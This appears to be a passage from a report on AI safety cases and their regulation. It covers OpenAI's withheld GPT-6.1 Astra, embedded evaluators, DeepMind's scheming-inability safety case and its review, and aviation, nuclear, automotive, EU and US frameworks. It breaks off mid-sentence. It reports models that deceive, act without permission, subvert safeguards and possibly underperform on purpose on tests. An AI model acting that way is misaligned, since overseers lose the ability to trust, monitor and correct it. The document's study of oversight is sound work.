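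An announcement that safety cases are in use does not show whether they are any good. To judge that, readers would need to know at least the top claims, the limits on risk and what the dissenters wrote. OpenAI gave something up when it paused some training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, but these decisions don't show that a safety case changed anyone's mind. Tests had found that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business.

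Outsiders may soon learn more. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. The blogger quotes the terms in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

- Training did not give the model a reason to subvert its safeguards.
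- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt.

These would make sensible sub-claims in a safety case, and each could turn out to be false. Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell the assessors only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

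OpenAI has also proposed requiring every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to cross a set capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor how the models work. The proposal does not settle who would enforce it.

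### Google DeepMind's framework and its published case

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before release and, since 2025, before some large-scale internal uses. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, a comparison on a personal website, describes this framework as more formal than those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

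Frameworks of this kind tend to be vague where a safety case needs an acceptance criterion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most wrote that they "may consider" serious steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. Several measured their own risk relative to competitors', so the whole industry could become more dangerous without any company breaking its own rules.

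In 2025, Google DeepMind also published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim is that the model is unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend, a behaviour known as scheming. The argument has two premises:

> To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs both the stealth of a top human expert and awareness of its own situation. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

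If both premises are true, the model cannot cause such harm. The first rests on earlier literature and an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The second premise rests on tests.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines the safety case as if DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. To counter likely confirmation bias among the people who wrote the safety case, the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe.

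| What a safety case needs | What Google DeepMind provided | Does it meet the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A top claim | The model cannot cause severe harm through scheming. | Yes, though it is unclear which tools and settings the claim covers. |
| An acceptance criterion | "Severe harm", with no definition and no probability | No |
| An argument | Two explicit premises that lead to the conclusion | Yes, but the first premise has little support. |
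| Evidence | Published tests of stealth and awareness | Yes, but it is much stronger for the test tasks than for real use. |
| An independent reviewer | An outside team, after publication and with little contact | Only in part |

Google DeepMind had written elsewhere that society, not the company, should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers could not assess the claim without a definition, so they defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They also had to guess whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a few researchers or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Gmail.

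Barrett and colleagues challenged the first premise with two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike accident meets the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold for severe harm. That one example still weakens the premise, because if an honest mistake can pass through ordinary controls and do that much harm, a misaligned model with the same access might not need exceptional stealth.

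The second premise has the same problem as the cyber template. The reviewers thought the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They reached the same two verdicts about its situational awareness. They also noted that Google DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

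The safety case could also quickly become invalid. A model is more useful when it is aware of its situation, so the developer has commercial reasons to build the ability whose absence is supposed to make the model safe. Barrett and colleagues wanted the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the document to decide about Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research. If it was only research, they judged it by a harsh standard. They could see the weaknesses because the company had written its argument down, and they praised the document for making an unusually explicit argument, listing some of that argument's defeaters, and publishing the tests.

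The review took about four person-months of work over three months. With closer contact, the reviewers could have sent the document back early and asked for the missing definitions. But the pace of releases makes even that difficult. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing its predecessor, so a review as long as this one would have finished well after the next model was due.

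## What is gained by using the two together?

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had to define "severe harm" themselves because the company had not. A standard could have required the company to define it before writing the argument. A safety case can explain why a standard's requirements are enough for a particular system, which most standards do not do. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, describes some engineers who rely on compliance alone, although the profession has not agreed on its standards, and others who write an assurance case but ignore the experience those standards contain. He thinks it sensible to combine standards with assurance cases.

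### One braking system, justified twice

Hawkins, Habli and colleagues compared the two approaches on five criteria in *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (2013). They justified the software of an aircraft's wheel-braking system once with an assurance case and once by the aviation guidance DO-178C.

| Criterion | Assurance case | DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The argument is explicit. | The argument is implicit, so readers have to work it out. |
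| Rationale | The author explains why the evidence is enough for this system. | The developer meets the objectives without having to explain why they are enough. |
| Amenability to review | Reviewers can challenge the reasoning, but they find it harder to check compliance. | Reviewers can check compliance against a fixed list, but they have no written argument to challenge. |
| Predictability | Lower, because the developer knows less about what an assessor will accept. | Higher, because the developer knows the objectives from the start. |
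| Effort | Somebody has to write the argument as well as collect the evidence. | The developer has to produce nearly all the same evidence, but no argument. |

DO-178C could supply nearly all the evidence that the assurance case needed, so a company that already follows it would not have to start again to produce one. The company would still have to write down why the evidence is enough, and to analyse the hazards in the software, which DO-178C does not require.

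Suppose the engineers responsible for the whole aircraft decide that the software must never apply the brakes during take-off. The software team designs a module that works out the aircraft's speed from its wheels. This creates a new way to fail, because the software may treat a take-off as slow taxiing if the speed reading freezes at a low value. DO-178C leaves hazards to the aircraft engineers, and the software team has to tell them about any requirement it adds, but they will hear about the frozen reading only if somebody on the software team has thought of it. A software hazard analysis matters here because it looks for such failures at each stage of the design.

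The comparison covers only one system, and the researchers, among them Tim Kelly, were advocates of assurance cases. Their criteria also favored the assurance case, since a document that must contain an explicit argument is almost bound to do better on clarity and rationale. Because the comparison was a worked example, not an experiment with two teams, it does not establish how much longer an assurance case takes or whether it leads to safer brakes.

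The finding about evidence may not apply to AI either, because much of the evidence under DO-178C traces code to written requirements, and the clinic's developer has no complete set of such requirements.

Another researcher, C. M. Holloway, tried to write down the argument that DO-178C leaves out and see what it depends on. *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262* (Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues) summarises his work, including the concept that "correct" software does not contribute to an unsafe state. That holds only if the requirements are themselves safe, and in the Boeing 777 incident near Perth they had a gap. Once the assumption is written down, a reviewer can ask who checked it.

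### Two legs in British nuclear plants

British nuclear regulators expect two lines of argument for software, which draw on both standards and safety cases. Guerra and Sheridan quote the requirements from the 2006 edition of the regulator's assessment principles. The first line, production excellence, consists of design practice that follows accepted standards, a quality assurance programme, and tests of every system function. The second is independent confidence-building, in which a team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished software, its design process and the tests. If the assessors find weaknesses in production, the operator has to add measures aimed at each one.

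The amount of work depends on how reliable the system has to be. Guerra and Sheridan mostly discuss modest targets, such as one failure in every 10 or 100 demands. For such targets, good commercial practice and records of the development process may support the first leg. The second might rest on tests at the plant, data from earlier use and the manufacturer's reputation.

They had helped to justify "smart" instruments (sensors containing software). For the first leg, they showed that the instruments complied with an acceptable standard. For the second, they assessed claims about accuracy, reliability and other behaviour, and looked for vulnerabilities in how the manufacturer had built the device. How much the second leg adds depends on how independent it is of the first, as the earlier arithmetic of combined arguments showed.

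Old instruments often lack records, because the manufacturer may have archived or lost the documents or the engineers may have left. The development process may also have been good practice 20 years ago but fall short of current standards. Guerra and Sheridan found that they could often make up for these problems with evidence about the product itself, by analysing the program, testing the instrument from outside and studying the faults users had reported over the years.

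A second kind of instrument is missing similar documents, but in this case the manufacturer never had a disciplined process. It did not practise configuration management, which means keeping track of which versions of the design, the program and the tests belong together. The assessors might have good test results and still not know whether those results came from the version they were about to install. Guerra and Sheridan write that in such cases, doubt about the process can be enough to undermine the case for the product.

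The clinic could have the same problem. Its developer's test found 11 errors in 1,000 messages. But suppose three people had been changing the assistant's instructions that week, and nobody recorded which wording was in use during the test. The clinic then couldn't tell which version of the assistant had that error rate, or whether that version still existed. It could repeat the test, but it could trust the new figure only if somebody recorded the version this time.

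Good record-keeping shows that the test results are about the assistant the clinic is using, which a safety case must establish. A management-system certificate could therefore be useful evidence in a safety case if the auditors had checked how the developer keeps track of versions. This is a more modest use of process evidence than the one its critics attack, since good record-keeping does not show that the assistant sorts messages well.

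The benefit also runs the other way. Guerra and Sheridan say that replacing an old plant instrument with a digital one is seldom "like for like", because the new technology brings new requirements that may affect the plant in unforeseen ways. The people involved often call it like for like anyway, and see little need to write down requirements. A standard gives the assessors grounds to insist on documents about how the instrument connects to the rest of the plant. The owner will need these documents later for maintenance.

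Some components give an assessor almost nothing to work with, such as an ordinary PC running Windows. Guerra and Sheridan describe a method called LowSIL for these:

1. Work out how the component could fail, including by responding too slowly.
2. Work out how each failure could lead to a hazard in the system around it.
3. Judge whether the existing safeguards are good enough.
4. If they are not, change the design of the surrounding system or, if that is impossible, the procedures people follow.

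The clinic could treat its supplier's language model the same way, since it cannot inspect that either. But engineers typically use LowSIL only where one failure in ten demands is acceptable, and the clinic wants the assistant to misplace fewer than one emergency in fifty.

Guerra and Sheridan, who worked for the consultancy Adelard, built their examples by altering and merging real assessments. The examples are good evidence of the problems assessors run into, but they cannot show that plants with two-legged justifications have fewer failures.

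### A standard that requires an argument

Some standards, such as the car-safety standard ISO 26262, require a safety case. Under ISO 26262, the developer can assemble the safety case largely from documents that other clauses already require. The danger is that the developer collects these documents without an argument to connect them, a problem the Military Aviation Authority repeatedly found in military aviation.

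Chowdhury and colleagues, from McMaster University and Toyota, tried to prevent this by turning the clauses of ISO 26262 into a template for an argument. Most clauses describe steps in a process. Engineers define the product, plan the safety work, analyse the hazards and then write a "functional safety concept", which sets out how the product will stay safe. The template turns each step into a claim and reverses the order. The claim that the concept is verified rests on the claim that the safety goals are verified, which rests on the existence of a safety plan, and so on down to the definition of the product. They could apply this reversal to 218 of the 349 core requirements, and every requirement they had come across fit the template in some way.

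ISO 26262 requires engineers to set an integrity level for each hazardous event by estimating how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. The template turns this requirement into claims that the engineers estimated each of these *correctly*. Someone can check that an estimate was made by finding the form, but to support the claim that it is correct, they need a reason to believe the number on the form.

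Many of the other claims are still about what engineers did. For example, "Safety goals are verified" is true if they carried out the verification, and the template does not explain why that kind of verification is enough for a particular car. The template does add the claim that the team has found all the hazards, which the standard's users might otherwise assume. To support this claim, the author has to argue that the search was thorough, that its results make further hazards unlikely, and that competent people did it. The template also sets the acceptance criteria for each piece of evidence before anyone builds the product, so the company can't lower them after seeing the results.

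ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 is more general. Its second part covers assurance cases for any property of any system. It sets requirements for their structure and contents, such as claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions, but not for the quality of those contents. The clinic receives about 730 emergency messages a year. Its doctors could write an assurance case that conforms to the standard for the claim that they will miss fewer than 400 of them, but conformity wouldn't show that the clinic is safe to rely on in an emergency.

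### What UL 4600 leaves open

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, prescribes the topics that a safety case must address, according to its publisher, Underwriters Laboratories. They include risk analysis, testing, data integrity, maintenance of safety over the vehicle's life, and the absence of a human driver who could step in when something fails. Like other lists of requirements, the standard makes omissions in a safety case easier to spot.

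But Underwriters Laboratories also states that UL 4600 defines no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, and does not cover road testing. Conformity therefore means that the developer has a safety case that deals with the required topics in the required way. Much of what a pedestrian would want to know remains a judgement about the content:

| Topic | What conformity can show | What remains a judgement |
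|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | The safety case identifies hazards and deals with them. | Whether the list is complete and the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Testing | The author explains how the tests support the claims. | Whether the tests resemble the roads the vehicle will use |
| People other than drivers | The author has considered how they interact with the vehicle. | Whether they will behave as the author expects |
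| Metrics | The developer has chosen measurements to follow. | Whether the measurements would reveal a danger in time |

A developer establishes conformity to UL 4600 through a self-audit and an independent assessment. The assessor may be an employee of the same company, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. A claim of conformity therefore does not always mean that an outside body certified the product, and a buyer should ask who the assessor was.

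UL 4600 sets no limit on risk. A single limit would have had to cover robot taxis, motorway lorries and slow delivery vehicles, although they endanger different people in different ways. The developer therefore has to find a limit elsewhere and defend it. Newer documents may help. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL4600 & ISO5083* (2026) recommends drawing on both UL 4600 and ISO 5083, another standard for automated driving, for claims about everything from the definition of a feature to the criteria for accepting its risk.

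Several standards on AI and safety now combine the two. In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) list UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 as documents that "mandate" an assurance argument. That word is too strong for the last one, since a technical report of this kind gives information and sets no requirements. They think long checklists are inadequate for AI, and propose that developers turn each safety requirement into a measurable property of the model and keep measuring it in use. For example, if a system that detects people misses a person in five successive frames, the developer would treat the corresponding claim as violated and look for the cause. They admit that translating safety requirements into such properties is very hard.

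### How outsiders reviewed Aurora and Waymo

Aurora, an American company that develops self-driving lorries, uses the two together. It says its safety case needs both product evidence, such as specifications and test results, and process evidence, which shows that people produced those documents systematically, with enough review and independence. Process evidence may include internal audits of whether staff follow the company's procedures. Guerra and Sheridan gave process evidence much the same role.

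In early 2026, while expanding its driverless network, Aurora hired Edge Case, a safety company, to review its safety case. Over three months, Edge Case examined the structure of the whole safety case and a sample of claims that it selected, and compared Aurora's work with UL 4600, ISO 26262 and other guidance. It found the safety case well structured, in line with industry best practice and actively maintained.

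These findings are about the safety case, but the press release presents them as a sign of the system's "readiness for America's highways", which is a claim about the lorries. It also describes the sampled claims as backed by facts, but does not give the sample size or any weaknesses the reviewers found.

Sampling is riskier for an argument than for a company's records. Suppose a safety case has 500 claims, all necessary for the conclusion, and exactly one is false. A reviewer who checks 100 at random has a one-in-five chance of finding it, and that one false claim may be enough to make the conclusion wrong. An auditor who misses one badly kept file among 500 can still be right that the company generally follows its procedures. Reviewers can improve their odds by choosing the claims that the rest of the argument depends on most, and Edge Case was free to do so.

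The reviewer, Edge Case, also had ties to its client, Aurora, and to UL 4600, one of the standards it used. Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although, according to the press release, he does not select projects or influence reports. Philip Koopman, who led the development of UL 4600, worked on it at Edge Case Research, as the company was then called. His work gave Edge Case unusual expertise in the standard, but the two ties make its review less independent than one by a company without them.

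Other reviews in the industry have differed in scope. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had earlier audited Aurora's safety management system, according to Aurora. It also audited the safety case programme at Waymo, which runs robot taxis. Waymo (2025) reports that the auditors read its policies on writing and managing safety cases, interviewed staff and checked that they applied the policies consistently. TÜV SÜD found that the programme followed guidance from an industry consortium and satisfied ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2.

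| Review | What the reviewers examined | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| TÜV SÜD at Aurora | The safety management system | The company manages safety in line with industry best practice. |
| TÜV SÜD at Waymo | The way the company writes, checks and manages its safety case | Staff follow a sound procedure for making the argument. |
| Edge Case at Aurora | The structure of the safety case and a sample of its claims | The argument is well organised, and the sampled claims have evidence behind them. |

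An outsider could easily describe all three as "an independent safety audit". Only Edge Case's review examined the claims about the vehicles, and none of the three announcements gives a level of risk that the reviewers judged acceptable. Waymo's audit gives some reason to expect a good safety case, just as an ISO/IEC 42001 audit gives some reason to expect a good AI model, but somebody still has to examine the safety case or the model itself.

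### Should an accepted argument become a rule?

If regulators repeatedly accept the same argument, they might save time by turning it into a requirement. Clymer and colleagues recommend this for AI, suggesting that regulators begin with soft guidelines on how they will assess safety cases, then turn safety cases into "hard standards" and formal processes "where appropriate". They argue that hard standards are more objective than guidelines and make developers more accountable.

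Feakins and colleagues object that turning a safety case into a hard standard defeats its purpose. Hard standards are rigid and static, whereas a safety case changes with its system. Goal-setting regulation uses safety cases because they are flexible and their arguments can be fitted to their context.

Suppose a regulator is impressed by the clinic's safety case and requires every user of such an assistant to have a nurse check the lower queues once an hour. A hospital with 5,000 messages a day, 50 of them emergencies, adopts the rule. As before, the assistant misplaces one emergency in fifty, and the nurses find nine in ten of those. The hospital follows the rule perfectly but still misses about 36 emergencies a year, compared with one or two at the clinic. The two doctors whose nurse already reads every message within ten minutes have to add an hourly check that achieves nothing.

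Other parts of the clinic's argument would apply more widely. Its first trial with the nurses was too easy. One rule could require every such trial to use messages the assistant has misplaced, and another could require the author to state a limit on missed emergencies before the trial begins. Both rules would suit the clinic, the hospital and the two doctors equally well, but neither settles how many nurses a hospital needs or how often they should check.

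The objection therefore applies most strongly to fixing a whole argument, with its safeguards and numbers, and much less to fixing definitions, test methods and the questions an author must answer. The two sides may not disagree much. Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep checking whether safety cases still hold, and to revoke certifications when they don't, so the arrangement they propose is not static. Feakins and colleagues would like industry standards for particular hazards of frontier AI, comparable to the integrity levels in ISO 26262, although they acknowledge long-standing doubts about such levels.

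If a committee turns part of an argument into a rule, it should publish the reasons with the rule, which the DO-178C committee did not do. A hospital that could read why the clinic's nurse checks once an hour would see that the reason depends on a volume of 200 messages a day.

A committee writing a standard for frontier AI would have very few accepted arguments to work from. If it based a rule on Google DeepMind's safety case, every company that complied would repeat the faults that reviewers found in that case. But even with today's methods of testing models, a standard could require each developer to define the harm it is ruling out, set a limit on its probability, and specify which tools and users the claim covers.

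## What do laws and industry bodies accept as proof?

European law accepts conformity to a standard as sufficient proof for some AI systems, unless somebody shows otherwise. For the most capable general-purpose models, it instead requires the developer to explain in writing why the risk is acceptable. American state laws mostly require a developer to publish its own safety rules and follow them. Because these are different kinds of proof, a company could provide one and still fall far short of another.

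### The European route for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies its most detailed product rules to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products such as lifts. Others have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. If the clinic were in Lyon, its assistant would probably fall under Annex III.

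The developer, whom the Act calls the provider, must meet the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most are goal-based. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. Article 9 requires an acceptance criterion but lets the provider choose it. The provider must test against thresholds it has set beforehand and judge the remaining risk acceptable.

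The word "appropriate" is too vague for an engineer to apply, so the Act relies on harmonised standards. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the technical detail. If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Article 40 then creates a presumption of conformity, which means the law presumes that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but they then have to show by their own means that they meet the requirements.

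### What the presumption is worth

The presumption determines who has to prove what. A harmonised standard might specify that makers of triage software test it on 2,000 messages from at least five clinics. If the developer in Lyon does so and keeps the records, a French inspector who doubts the assistant's accuracy can't simply ask the developer to justify the test from scratch. She has to find a departure from the standard or a fault in the standard itself. A competitor that designed its own test would have to defend the design, even if its assistant misplaced the same number of emergencies.

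The Act distinguishes this presumption from a finding of safety. Article 79 lists shortcomings in a harmonised standard as one possible reason a system breaks the rules. Under Article 82, if a system complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or rights, the authorities can order the provider to deal with the danger.

The presumption also extends no further than the standard. A developer that follows a harmonised standard on record-keeping gets no help with accuracy.

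### Who carries out the assessment

| Type of system | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|
| Most uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and triage | The provider |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

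A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products under a particular law. Many people assume that one inspects every high-risk AI system, but for most uses in Annex III the provider checks itself. It confirms that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, compares the system's technical documentation with Articles 9 to 15, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system in use match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. (The clinic's assistant might also count as a medical device, in which case a notified body would probably have to take part.)

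Even when a notified body takes part, it may not examine the product closely. Locherer and colleagues describe three routes for safety components that use machine learning under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The notified body can examine a sample of the product, after which the manufacturer vouches for production, or it can examine the individual unit, or it can assess the manufacturer's quality management. Assessing quality management supports a narrower conclusion about any one machine, for the same reasons that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does.

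Locherer and colleagues also think notified bodies lack an accepted, systematic way to assess AI, and they cite a warning that there may be too few of these bodies. They propose that developers supply an assurance argument, which an assessor could check one claim at a time without retesting the complete system. Developers would then use a safety case to show conformity. The paper offers no trial in which this approach led assessors to better decisions, and it describes the law before its 2026 amendment.

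### Standards that arrived late

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce the AI standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed that date. The first draft to reach public comment, prEN 18286 on quality management, did so on 30 October 2025. A company that follows a draft standard gets no presumption of conformity.

The delay left companies facing legal duties without the standards meant to explain them, so the EU postponed the duties. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products covered by other safety laws apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Companies must meet the requirements from those dates even if some standards are still missing.

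Europe needed a new quality-management standard two years after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared because ISO/IEC 42001 is built around risks to an organisation's own objectives and lets the organisation choose its criteria and controls. The AI Act addresses harm to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and it doesn't let the clinic's developer leave out human oversight, even with a well-written justification.

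Article 17 of the Act also lists what a provider's quality management must include, such as procedures for testing the system before, during and after development, monitoring it in use and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The committee wrote prEN 18286 to match that article. A company that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will have done some of the work needed to meet the new standard, but conformity to it would be evidence only about quality management.

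### The model report

The Act treats general-purpose models separately. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that could spread through the EU. The developer can try to rebut this presumption. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

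No harmonised standard covers these duties yet. Companies can instead follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. A company can use the Code to demonstrate that it complies, but signing does not give it the presumption of conformity in Article 40.

The Code's chapter on safety and security requires the developer to send a model report to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable. Of the laws and codes discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring a safety case.

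| Part of a safety case | Counterpart in the model report | How well do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The model's systemic risks are acceptable. | Closely, although the claim is about a model and all its uses, not one setting. |
| Operating context | A description of the model, its abilities and how people are expected to use it | Partly, because nobody can describe every use |
| Acceptance criterion | Measurable risk tiers, set in advance by the developer, plus a safety margin | Partly. The tiers usually describe abilities, with no limit on the probability of harm. |
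| Argument | A detailed justification | Partly, since it needs no particular structure and may leave steps unstated |
| Evidence | Results of tests, analysis of the risks and a description of the safeguards | Closely |
| Defeaters | Foreseeable conditions in which the justification would stop holding | Partly. The developer need not list its present doubts. |
| Independent review | Reports by outside evaluators, or reasons for having none | Partly, because evaluators may test the model without reviewing the argument |
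| Maintenance | Updates when something undermines the justification, and at least every six months for the most capable models | Closely |

Among other faults, reviewers found that Google DeepMind's safety case never defined "severe harm". The Code would have fixed this, because it requires developers to define their tiers in measurable terms. But a developer can still define them leniently, and the AI Office then has to decide whether a limit the company chose for itself is good enough. Outsiders can't help much with that decision, because the company doesn't have to publish more than a summary.

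Developers have started to write for several regulators at once. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with the Code and with Californian law. The framework covers cyber attacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI describes its separate Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond legal requirements.

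### What American states ask developers to show

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a summary of their assessments when they release a new model. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before passing the bill. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

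Other measures say more about auditors. The entries for SB 813 and AB 1405 describe the bills as their sponsors introduced them in 2025.

| Measure | What it asks for | What an auditor or certifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A published framework, conduct that matches it, and a report at each release | The law requires no audit. |
| California, SB 813 | A voluntary certificate from a private body chosen by the state's attorney general | Whether the developer has reduced risk to a level set out in that body's plan |
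| California, AB 1405 | Registration of AI auditors, with rules on their reports and conflicts of interest | Whatever the audit in question is about |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A published framework and, from 2028, an independent audit every year | Mainly whether the developer follows its own framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | A published framework, conduct that matches it, and prompt incident reports | The law requires no annual audit. |

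New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

An audit against a developer's own framework can miss the most important question. Suppose a company's framework allows release if a model fails at least half of 50 hacking tasks. The model fails 30 and succeeds at 20, so the company releases it. An auditor in Illinois could confirm this from the records and report full compliance. She would not have to ask whether those results show that criminals can't use the model to break into a hospital's computers.

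Such an audit may reward a weak framework, since modest promises are easier to keep. The defence is that the framework is public, so critics can challenge a weak one before anything goes wrong. The framework also gives the state something definite to enforce, because a court can decide whether a company ran the 50 tasks it promised much more easily than whether 50 was the right number.

Under SB 813, private certifiers would come closer to judging whether a model is safe enough, because they would have to define acceptable risk themselves and assess developers against that definition. A certified developer would also have a better defence if sued over an injury. This resembles the European presumption, except that the benefit comes in a lawsuit. But a developer could look for the certifier with the loosest definition of acceptable risk, unless the attorney general kept such certifiers out.

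AB 1405 addresses the auditor's honesty instead. Its rules on registration and conflicts of interest make it harder for a company to hire an auditor biased in its favor, but even an independent auditor will produce a poor audit from an inadequate checklist.

### A promise at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and includes no penalties or government certification.

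The outside auditor has to find out whether a company's controls work as intended. This again leaves open whether the intended controls are adequate. The National Law Review notes that the accord sets no detailed technical standards for what auditors must test.

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore start work before those standards are in place.

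A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* says that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that breaks a public commitment, and that audited procedures could help courts tell a reckless company from one that had an unforeseeable accident. Both points concern the company's conduct, which matters to an injured person's claim but doesn't establish whether the model is safe.

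### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing a joint standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination in September. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

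Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited people familiar with the plan as saying that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight. They had first wanted federal oversight, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that this idea stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The body's name is tentative, and by 4 December nobody had reliably reported a launch.

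According to the reports that Stan summarises, the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. If so, it would combine some functions of a standards committee and an accreditation body. A common test would let a buyer compare two companies' results, which is hard when each chooses its own tasks. But the companies being audited would have founded the organisation that certifies their auditors.

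The companies modelled the planned authority on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves most of its rules. The planned authority would have no such overseer, and the reports do not describe its enforcement powers. If a company could leave without a penalty whenever it disliked a rule, the authority would look more like a trade association than like FINRA.

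An international declaration in November took a looser approach. Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed common technical standards and some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. The signatories also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* A shared format would make gaps easier to notice, but the assessments could still be wrong.

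### OpenAI's checks at capability thresholds

OpenAI's proposals became more specific during the autumn. In September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. On 30 November, its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, including the check at each capability threshold that InfoCom described. The idea builds on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree in advance how much their monitoring must improve before each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

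To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI would use perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, one piece at a time. For a text of *N* pieces, it is:

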